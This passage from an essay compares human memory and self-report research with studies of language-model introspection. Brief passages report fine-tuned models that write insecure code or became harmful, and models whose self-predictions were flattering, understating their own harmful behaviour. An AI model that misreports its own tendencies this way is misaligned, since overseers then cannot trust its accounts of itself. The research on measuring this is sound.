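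The best-known test of this kind is the card-sorting test that H.M. took, in which the sorting principle changes after ten correct cards in a row. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) recounts that Milner gave it to patients before and after surgeons removed part of the frontal lobe. Those who lost tissue from its upper outer surface completed an average of 3.3 of the six stages before surgery and 1.4 afterwards. They tended to keep sorting by the old principle. The scores alone do not show that they knew better, because someone who had not worked out the new principle would also keep using the old one. But *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) cites Milner's 1963 study as an early report of patients who could state a requirement but failed to meet it.

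H.M., by contrast, sorted the cards correctly on this test but misdescribed how he did it. Together the cases resemble a double dissociation between saying and doing, but to establish one, examiners would have to question both kinds of patient in the same way and at the same point.

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, used a task in which the experimenter states the rule, so nobody has to discover it. Pairs of letters or numbers flash up side by side, two and a half pairs a second, and the person reads out the letters on one side only. Near the end of each trial, a plus sign means "watch the right from now on" and a minus sign means "watch the left". Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, although all 15 could repeat the rule before and after, and labels on the table reminded them which sign meant which side. Five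 of seven patients with frontal damage failed in the same way. Duncan and his colleagues called this goal neglect, which means disregarding a requirement that one has understood and remembered.

Goal neglect also affects how two of the model studies should be read. Some healthy people explain a rule correctly and then break it for a dozen trials, which undermines the claim that no human would do this. Goal neglect was also closely linked to scores on a problem-solving test, and in the group of 90, nobody who scored well above average neglected the sign. Five doctoral students are therefore a poor guide to how often people in general would forget to apply a new rule.

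### What the patients and the models have in common

People and language models both do worse when they have several requirements to meet. In an experiment that Bhandari and Duncan describe, people neglected a rule more often if they had also heard instructions for a second task, even though they had been told that they would not have to do that task. Bhandari and Duncan found that the grouping of rules matters more than their total number, because extra rules did harm only when they belonged to the same part of the task. Researchers could easily test this on models by adding unused rules to a conversation, either to the procedure under test or to an unrelated one.

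An established habit can also override a new instruction. Patients with frontal lobe damage keep sorting by colour after the rule changes, and young children who can say the new sorting rule often keep using the old one. A model that reads that a file's destination comes first, but still puts the source first, is similarly falling back on what it learned earlier.

The main difference is that people with goal neglect can usually do what they neglect. When Duncan and Baddeley tested 41 people in their sixties and pointed out each mistake, all of them eventually followed the sign, and those who had got it right once rarely failed again. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded once in 135 attempts, whatever instructions it received. That looks more like inability than neglect, but none of the instructions told it which requirement it had missed, so it never got the kind of help that worked for the older people.

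The two also differ in where their statements come from. The people in these experiments repeated a rule that they had heard minutes earlier and had to apply at once. A model that defines the sunk cost fallacy may be reproducing one of the thousands of definitions in its training text. The rules that Qin and colleagues taught during a conversation are a fairer comparison. To test for goal neglect, they would need to ask each model for the rule after it failed, then point out the mistake and see whether it succeeded on the next case.

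## Models that report behaviour they were trained into

Developers can teach a model a behaviour without describing it, by fine-tuning it on examples alone. The model then behaves differently, but its later conversations contain no explanation of what changed. It is in a similar position to E.P. and G.P., who learned from over a thousand choices which objects to pick but could not sort the same objects into right and wrong. In several experiments, however, models could describe some of what this training had taught them. They should have been unable to do so if training had given them only the kind of knowledge E.P. and G.P. had.

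How much these reports show depends on what they describe. "I take risks" describes a tendency, which an observer could also notice by watching enough choices. "I looked up 6+9" describes a computation, a step inside the model that helped produce one answer. "The hint changed my answer" falls between the two, because it names a cause of one answer but none of the steps from the hint to that answer. Claude's account of 36+59 misdescribed the computation, and a model could report its tendencies accurately and still make the same mistake.

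### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Jan Betley and colleagues began this line of work with *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over safe payments or writing code with security holes. The examples included no statement that the model took risks or wrote bad code. They then asked the models about themselves without showing them any of their earlier choices. According to *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

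Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open models. After a very small adjustment to a single layer, a model trained to gamble described itself as risk-seeking in all of its answers, and one trained on insecure code reported it in 85%. In the third test, the researchers trained a model to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word. The model revealed the word in 66% of its answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

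Some of these questions barely differ from the training task. A model that has learned to pick gambles may answer "risk" to "risk or safety?" because that is the riskier option. The questions about code are a better test, because a one-word verdict is very different from a computer program. The model passed this test, whereas E.P. and G.P. failed when the form of the question changed in a comparable way.

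The model may still make these reports without examining anything about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost the whole effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal representation. Training may therefore push the model towards the general idea of risk, so that it both chooses gambles and describes itself with words like "bold". *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) similarly suggests that Betley's results arose because the original training text already linked unsafe code with people's admissions of writing it. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the success of steering vectors as a sign that these reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

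Other results fit both readings. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made harmful by fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after corrective training. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to respond to prompts with randomly chosen words, and could then answer correctly when asked what its first word would be, without training on that question. It may have produced the trained word only because the question contained the same prompt.

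### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues wanted reports too detailed for a general association to explain. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each flat had five attributes, such as its ceiling height, and the better flat was the one with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

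where each x is the value of an attribute and each w is how much Macbeth cares about it. The researchers drew every w at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each decision-maker, without ever stating the weights.

They then used thousands of new choices to work out the weights each model was using, and separately asked the model to state those weights without showing it its choices. The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and those the model used.

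| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 means about 55%. The original models scored near zero, so common sense was little help. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, so it could not have memorised the answers. This training also helped with 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

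This is strong evidence that models can put into words something they learned only from examples. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the preferences belonged to Macbeth. A person who read 50 of Macbeth's choices might conclude that he likes high ceilings, but they would have learned about Macbeth rather than about themselves. The models may have learned similar facts during training and used them both to choose and to report. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on the choices might have produced accurate reports as a side effect.

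The weights also describe a tendency, though in numbers. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and natural light a weight of 30. Flat A has values of 0.8 for ceiling height and 0.2 for light, and flat B has 0.5 and 0.9. A model could score each flat separately, which gives 54 for A and 57 for B. Or it could compare them one attribute at a time, so that A gains 18 for its ceilings and B gains 21 for its light. Flat B comes out ahead by 3 either way. The two methods always agree, so a correct report of the weights would not reveal which one the model used.

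### Models that learn to choose before they can report

In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices and tested versions saved during training. An early version chose largely as intended but could not yet report accurately how it chose. The weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. In a later version, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Between the two versions, the researchers trained the model only on more choices, never on reports.

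Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their behaviour accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report the opposite of what they did, and the researchers cannot explain why.

They attribute the delay to preferences first settling in layers too late for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when a later pass looks back at earlier tokens, so a process in layer 38 cannot use a preference that first takes effect in layer 49. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, the model gave markedly better reports than when they also trained later layers.

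Atkinson and colleagues also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. This suggests that an accurate report often draws on the same stored preference as the choice, rather than agreeing with it by chance. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so we cannot tell from a model's score whether its report does so. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate reporter with a low score might be confabulating a report that happens to be correct.

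The early version may also have had information that its reports didn't reflect. In the one training run where the researchers let the model reason in writing before reporting, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. The model could have generated hypothetical choices and inferred the weights from them, as an observer would. Either way, the test without written reasoning seems to have failed Shanks and St. John's Sensitivity Criterion.

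In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that training widened the gap between a model's behaviour and its reports of that behaviour. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes from which he had removed garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. After training, the model left out all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. When asked what a traditional chef would use that it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48.

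The model had also largely stopped mentioning these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use, naming at least one of them for 36% of dishes, compared with 93% before. This makes the result weaker evidence of a skill without a description, because a model that avoids the word "garlic" everywhere cannot say that it avoids garlic. Agarwal also reports that the model predicted its own use of each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy. However, recipes in the data behind that figure left out garlic only 19% of the time, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of dishes, so the figure is little evidence about the trained model.

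### Training a model to explain its own workings

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closest to asking a model to report a computation. They used interpretability methods to obtain correct answers about a model's internal workings, then trained both a copy of that model and a different model to give those answers. If a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, its copy should do better than the different model.

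They asked three kinds of question:

- What does a given internal feature respond to? The answer might be "city names".
- What happens to the output if researchers replace part of the model's internal state? While it reads "Paris is the capital of", they might insert numbers from "Rome is the capital of", which could change the answer to Italy.
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "The answer is B"?

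The first row of the table gives a similarity score out of 100 between the model's description and a reference description. The other rows give the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| | Model studied | Trained copy of itself | Different trained model | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Replacing an internal state | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
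| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The results before training show that models explain little by default. Qwen said that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but removing it would have changed the answer in about two thirds. The large gains from training show that this kind of explanation can be taught.

The copy's advantage is harder to interpret. On features, the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, slightly above the copy, so a closely related model did as well as the model itself. Li and colleagues accept that similarity between the two models' internal representations predicts success. On the second question, they also trained a copy without showing it the inserted numbers. It still scored 59.9, so more than half of the copy's lead over Llama did not depend on reading that internal state.

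On the third question, Qwen's copy can take an obvious shortcut by answering the question while ignoring the hint and checking whether the result is different. Llama can do the same, but will often get its own answer instead of Qwen's. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility for an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models trained to predict properties of their own answers did better than other models trained on the same data. Similarly, a person can predict how they would answer a quiz question by answering it, without knowing how they arrive at the answer.

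These questions concerned the model's internal workings more directly than those about risk or flats. But the researchers supplied the feature or inserted state they asked about, so the copy did not have to find out which features had produced an answer or put them in order, as it would have to do to explain how it added 36 and 59.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests causes that nobody planted in the prompt. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The training also helped with prompts from new sources and with planted hints.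 The researchers do not claim that this involves privileged access, and they use "explanation" to mean a testable statement about behaviour, not about internal computation.

Training on correct reports can also teach a model to produce them without using the internal state they are supposed to describe. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary training had this result, and altering the internal state during training fixed the problem. One would expect this to help, because a model that guesses the state from its prompt will be wrong when researchers change the state but not the prompt.

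### Would an outside observer do as well?

A model may infer an accurate report from evidence that anyone could use, so accuracy alone does not show privileged access. A model's "temperature" setting controls how random its choice of words is, and a model can sometimes say whether its own is high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes work showing that such reports follow the style of the text the model has just written, whatever the actual setting, so a reader of that text could make the same guess.

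Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in 21 open models that nobody had trained to report on themselves. They used pairs of sentences that mostly differed in one grammatical detail, and measured each model's preference as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than those of a very similar model.

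Models were mostly right about grammar by both measures, but the correlation between their answers and their preferences never exceeded 0.25. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models were, a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched another model's. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. This is good evidence that models do not answer questions about grammar by consulting their own probabilities. Training might still give them this ability, and they may be able to report other things about themselves.

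In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar ran the most thorough test of current models. They measured how 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, behaved in nine evaluations. One measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how its behaviour would vary across situations, for example from one subject to another.

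When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same models what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and 0.35 when they used other models' answers about themselves to predict a model's behaviour. The newest models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

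This result and the accurate reports of gambling and insecure code don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Betley and colleagues gave a model one strong, unusual tendency and asked the model to describe it. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a tendency that nobody had deliberately taught would be stronger. They suggest that the rate of a behaviour across many situations exists only in the weights and isn't represented in any single forward pass. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour can add a stored fact about that rate, but in their experiments it also changed the behaviour, so the model could end up describing what it used to do.

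*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what the model will do next. In every model family tested, the models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also showed it, and they do not produce any. A model may therefore have more information to use when explaining a particular answer than when forecasting a general rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but not universal or reliable.

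Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but this would not count as reporting on them. They also require evidence that the model represents its own states as states. In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had inserted a concept into their internal state. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often mistook these for insertions, which suggests that they had detected something unusual but could not identify its source.

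Researchers could run a similar test on addition. They could train Claude to explain its sums accurately, then ask it for 36+59 while replacing the internal feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The answer should change to 98. Claude's explanation should mention 9+9 if it draws on the computation, but would still mention 6+9 if it is based on the visible text.

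## Where the human cases match language models and where they do not

A person and a model can give equally false accounts for unrelated reasons, so we need to compare causes as well as behaviour. For each human pattern, the table lists the likely cause, the evidence that would show the same pattern in a model, and whether researchers have found that evidence.

| Human pattern | Likely cause in people | What would match it in a model | Found so far? |
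|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesic patients improve without remembering the practice | Damage to the medial temporal lobe | Some knowledge comes with a memory of training and some does not | No: none of it does |
| E.P. and G.P. pick the right objects but cannot sort them | Habit learning without declarative memory | It answers the trained question but fails a different one that needs the same information | For some facts and preferences, not for others |
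| Experts leave out steps | Automatic steps, obvious steps or poor questions | Its explanation omits steps that researchers have traced | Partly: explanations rarely mention a hint that changed the answer |
| Split-brain patients give false reasons | The cause did not reach the speaking hemisphere | Its explanation is false because later passes cannot use the cause | False explanations, yes; lack of access, not shown |
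| Children report their old method after switching | The new method is fast and unfamiliar | Training changes its method but not its description | No known test |
| Practised learners stop counting | Memorised answers, perhaps faster steps | It no longer needs the written steps | Yes, but researchers deleted the steps |
| Golfers and eyewitnesses do worse after describing | Disputed | It does worse after describing a task it has finished | No known test |
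| Patients with frontal damage state a rule while breaking it | Neglect of a rule they remember | It states the rule, breaks it, and follows it once someone points out the mistake | The first two; no known test of the third |

Language models match people's behaviour more often than they match the causes of that behaviour. Where a match is incomplete, researchers have usually not run the test that would identify the cause.

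### The same weights answer and explain

The contrast between amnesic patients and patients with Parkinson's disease suggests that the brain learns facts and habits partly in different regions, the medial temporal lobe and the basal ganglia. A language model has no known counterpart to either region. The same weights produced both the answer 95 and the sentence about carrying the 1, and gradient descent set all of them. Even the small set of representations that Claude can put into words comes from the same training as the rest.

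The nearest candidate for a similar division comes from *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, in which Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the human distinction in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. The researchers trained a small network to memorise random token sequences, as a stand-in for declarative memory, and to search graphs by a fixed rule, as a stand-in for procedural skill. They then taught it something new while letting only one of the two parts change.

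The network learned a new search rule to 91.2% accuracy when training changed only the part of attention that selects which tokens to read, and to 90.5% when training changed only the neurons. With an equal number of trainable weights, the neurons reached about 86%. For new random sequences, the neurons stored 2.8 bits per trainable weight and the selecting part of attention stored 1.5. The contrast for facts was sharper in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could recall 92% of newly taught facts after training only the neurons but 1% after training only the selecting part of attention.

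Each part did better than the other at one kind of learning, which is the crossover Shallice requires. But this crossover is only in how easily each part learns. Removing any one part destroyed both abilities, whereas H.M. could still talk and draw after losing both hippocampi. Neither task required the network to explain anything.

### Opposite deficits in a single network

Even opposite patterns of loss after damage do not prove that a network or a brain contains separate systems. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed this with an example from reading. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The usual inference would be that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

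Plaut used a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. A concrete word such as "tent" had more features of meaning than an abstract word such as "rent". One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and a second, "clean-up" set corrected a rough meaning towards one the network had learned. Concrete words benefited more from this correction because they had more features, while abstract words depended more on the first set. Damage to the first set therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete ones.

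One might object that the two sets of connections are separate systems under another name. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the result and thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call the damaged places "modules". He also warns that very small networks can produce false double dissociations, because a single unit may matter so much that it acts as a module. In his simulations, the false dissociations disappeared as the networks grew.

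In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) damaged only one set of connections in a simpler network. Of 100 damaged copies, most did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. However, they counted even small differences, and random damage will always leave some copies slightly worse at one kind of word and some at the other. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about patients. If the difference between two scores averages zero across 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about two patients will be better at the first task by more than 20 points, and about two will be better at the second by that much. If researchers publish only those four cases, they will seem to have found a double dissociation.

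McClelland and Lupyan give a clearer example in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. They trained a network on the past tenses of regular and irregular English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular verbs but only 22% of the irregular ones. When they left the network whole but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, it learned 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the irregular ones. Each version learned far more of one kind of verb than the other version did, although the same network processed both kinds.

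In the second version, the network was undamaged, but what it learned from was faulty. A language model might similarly describe its arithmetic badly because its training text contains few accurate descriptions of how models add. It could then have an explain-execute gap without having separate systems for adding and explaining. Even if damage in one place ruined a model's sums and damage in another ruined its explanations, researchers would know only that the two places contribute differently to the two tasks.

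### Trained knowledge and knowledge in the conversation

Like an amnesic patient with a new skill, a trained model can add but has no memory of learning to. It also has no memory of learning the facts it can state, such as that Rome is the capital of Italy, or of encountering a famous speech that it may recite word for word. H.M. could remember being at school but not practising the star-tracing task, so the missing memory distinguished his new skill from his older knowledge. A model has no memory of acquiring any of its trained knowledge, so the missing memory doesn't distinguish one part of that knowledge from another.

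Park (2026), in *Position*, concludes that language models have only implicit memory, a term that covers skills, habits and other learning that people do not consciously recall. Park notes that models learn gradually, by correcting errors, and spread what they learn over many weights. But in people, slow learning can also produce knowledge of facts. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus stores an experience at once, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually builds up general knowledge from many experiences. On that view, a model resembles the neocortex, and the facts it has learned resemble those H.M. still knew from before his operation.

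Park replies that models cannot use their facts as flexibly as people can. The main evidence is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training text that X is Y's son may be unable to say that Y is X's parent. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) add in *Latent learning* that the same models easily make this inference when the original sentence is in the prompt. This is the closest parallel to E.P. and G.P., because the new question needs the same information in a different form, and the models' success with the sentence in the prompt shows that the question itself is not too hard.

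The match is still imperfect. The model can state the fact it learned, so its knowledge is declarative by the usual definition, although E.P.'s was not. People who can state a fact can usually use it flexibly, and vice versa. There are exceptions; for example, most people can recite the alphabet far more easily forwards than backwards. Models seem to have one of these abilities without the other more often than people do. But models also sometimes pass tests of this kind, as when a model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure.

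Lampinen and colleagues trace the failures to a lack of latent learning, the learning of information that is useless now but may help later. For example, a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will ignore food in a maze, but once hungry it will go straight to where the food was. In some experiments, damage to the hippocampus impaired this ability. When the researchers gave a network a retrieval system guaranteed to put relevant past examples back into its context (the text it is currently reading), the network did better on many of their tests.

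The context does some of what the medial temporal lobe does for people. A model can read a fact once, use it in a form it has never practised, and say where in the conversation it came from. H.M. could do this only while he held the fact in mind, whereas a model can do it while the text remains in its context. The model loses the fact when the text is gone, unless the model or its user has saved it elsewhere. A comparison with amnesia therefore has to specify whether the knowledge is in the weights or in the context.

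### What a model can still use when it explains

The forward passes that produced Claude's explanation of its sum could still read some of its earlier results, but only in layers above the ones that had produced those results. Suppose a 40-layer model first works out the final 5 in layer 20, at the equals sign. Later passes can read the 5 from layer 21 onwards, which leaves 20 layers to turn it into words. If the 5 first appeared in layer 39, only one layer would be left, and if it first appeared in layer 40, later passes could get it only from the printed answer.

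Unlike P.S.'s speaking hemisphere, then, Claude may have had the information and not used it.

Peng and colleagues found that a network can store information it cannot retrieve. They reset the selecting part of attention to random numbers, then retrained the network on a tenth of the sequences it had memorised. It recovered up to 42% of what it had memorised of the other nine tenths without retraining on them, so that information must have survived in other parts of the network. When they reset the neurons instead, the network recovered almost nothing. This information was in the weights, not in states left over from an earlier answer, but when a model cannot report its method, researchers also need to distinguish between information that is missing and information the model cannot retrieve.

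A model's access to its earlier states also differs from a person's memory of having done something. A person who reads someone else's answer does not gain a memory of working it out. But a model computes its internal states from the text, whoever wrote it, so if a researcher types in the whole conversation, including the answer 95, the model arrives at essentially the same states as if it had given the answer itself.

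Researchers could use this to run a version of the swapped-photograph experiment. They would change 95 to 85 in the conversation and ask the model how it got that answer. If the model confidently described adding the ones and carrying, although its states at the equals sign still favoured 95, it would be explaining an answer it had not given, like the man who praised the earrings of a woman he had not chosen.

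Researchers could also imitate split-brain surgery by preventing the explanation from attending to the equals sign and to any later tokens that might have copied its results, while leaving the digits visible. If the explanation stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the blocked states. If it changed, they would also need to try blocking unrelated tokens, to check that the change did not come from a general disruption of the model. Unlike a surgeon, they could then restore the connection and repeat the test on thousands of sums.

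### Explanations learned from other people

A child learns from adults how to talk about adding, but when she says "I counted up from 9", she is usually describing steps she noticed a few seconds earlier. Claude probably learned to describe addition mainly from people's descriptions of it.

The difference is smaller for people who noticed nothing they could report. They may rely on common ideas about why anyone would judge that way, like the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's study whose explanations matched outsiders' guesses. Claude may similarly rely on common descriptions of addition. But people can also learn to correct their explanations, as when a teacher watches a child count on her fingers and corrects her account of what she did. Researchers have begun to give models similar feedback, and models trained on correct reports of their preferences became more accurate about preferences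 the reports had not covered.

### Papers that take the human distinction as a guide

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, say that applying the human distinction between knowing how and knowing that to language models is "more than analogy", because models learn from human text and their internal representations partly correspond to human language processing. They do not claim that models contain separate declarative and procedural systems. Learning from human text would also make a model's explanations sound human even if its computations were unlike a person's.

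Their system is for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. It keeps one list of facts about the environment, such as that nobody can see what is in a closed container, and another of advice, such as to keep searching after finding the first of several objects. In one set of tests, combining this system with an existing method raised the overall score by 15.4 percentage points. But both lists consist of sentences that the model reads, so both are declarative knowledge as the term is used in research on amnesia.

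Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, also use "procedural" for something written down. They propose giving agents a graph of goals and prerequisites. For example, making a diamond axe in the game *Minecraft* requires diamonds, and mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. They want knowledge that people can inspect and edit, which is nearly the opposite of the procedural memory that amnesic patients had. They call the division of memory into types a "useful idealization" and say that models have no clear counterpart to the way human memories gradually change from one type to another.

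However, the graph could narrow the explain-execute gap. If the program rejects any action whose prerequisites the agent has not met, a record of the graph accurately shows which rules constrained the agent, but not how the model chose among the permitted actions.

*SAGE-VQA* (2026) reports that a system for answering questions about images scored higher when it could retrieve stored facts and past cases, and higher still when it could also retrieve stored procedures. This is a good reason to store procedures as well as facts and cases, and it would be equally good if the human brain had only one kind of memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) relies more on the brain, saying that studies of amnesia "validate" a separate procedural layer in agents, although it also calls its design an engineering construct. Those studies are evidence about people,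 and only tests on agents can show whether the layer is useful in agents.

Two other papers use the human distinction to predict where models will fail. In *InvestPhilBench*, Chen and Qu (2026) start from Anderson's theory that people turn instructions into skills through practice. They infer that models trained on text should know the parts of a procedure but lose track of its order and stopping points. They test whether models can reconstruct and apply the methods of well-known investors. Warren Buffett, for instance, first asks whether he understands the business. He has said that he does not understand pharmaceutical companies, so a model applying his method to one should stop at that step.

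In a pilot, scores were 16 percentage points lower on the first procedural questions than on the hardest factual ones. Chen and Qu now call that drop an artifact, because four newer models scored slightly higher on the procedural questions. They still see a deficit because the best models scored only about 0.77 for reconstructing procedures when graded step by step, although one leading model scored 0.93 overall. Only procedural questions are graded step by step, so those scores cannot show that procedures are harder for models than facts. The prediction also assumes that training on text involves no practice, but GPT-2 Small learned to multiply by repeatedly predicting the steps and answers of worked examples.

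Park predicts that without something like a hippocampus, models will be limited in logical reasoning and in judging what they know. The success of current models in advanced mathematics makes the prediction about reasoning hard to defend. Amnesia does not support it well either, because H.M. had an above-average IQ after losing both hippocampi. Park attributes models' success to the enormous amount of text they learn from and to a more efficient learning method than the brain's.

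Park also applies an uneven standard of evidence. Park treats a model's failure on a problem closely related to one it can solve as evidence that it lacks explicit memory, but does not treat a later success as evidence against that claim, because developers may have added similar problems to its training. Park does propose a fairer test, which is to train a model on no multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply.

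### Tests worth borrowing

One reason to avoid names such as "procedural memory" and "split-brain" when describing models is that they can lead readers to assume a cause before anyone has looked for one. The human experiments are still useful because psychologists had to rule out other explanations for the same behaviour. For example, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) cites Cohen and Squire's study and lists learning through practice as a separate ability to test, without needing to assume that models have separate memory systems.

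The object-pair experiment would transfer especially well to language models. Researchers could invent several hundred objects and fine-tune a model to choose the correct one from each pair, without any text identifying the correct objects. They could then test the model on the trained pairs, on new pairings and on sorting all the objects into two lists. A second model would not be fine-tuned but would have the correct objects listed in its prompt. If the fine-tuned model failed only at sorting, and the second model succeeded, the result would match E.P. and G.P.'s more closely than the reversal curse does. With hundreds of objects instead of 16, the test would also detect partial knowledge.

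The researchers could then look for the cause, which nobody could do with the patients. If a probe could read which objects were correct from the model's activations while it was failing to sort them, the information would be present in the model. If strengthening that signal then enabled the model to sort them, the failure would have come from not using the information.
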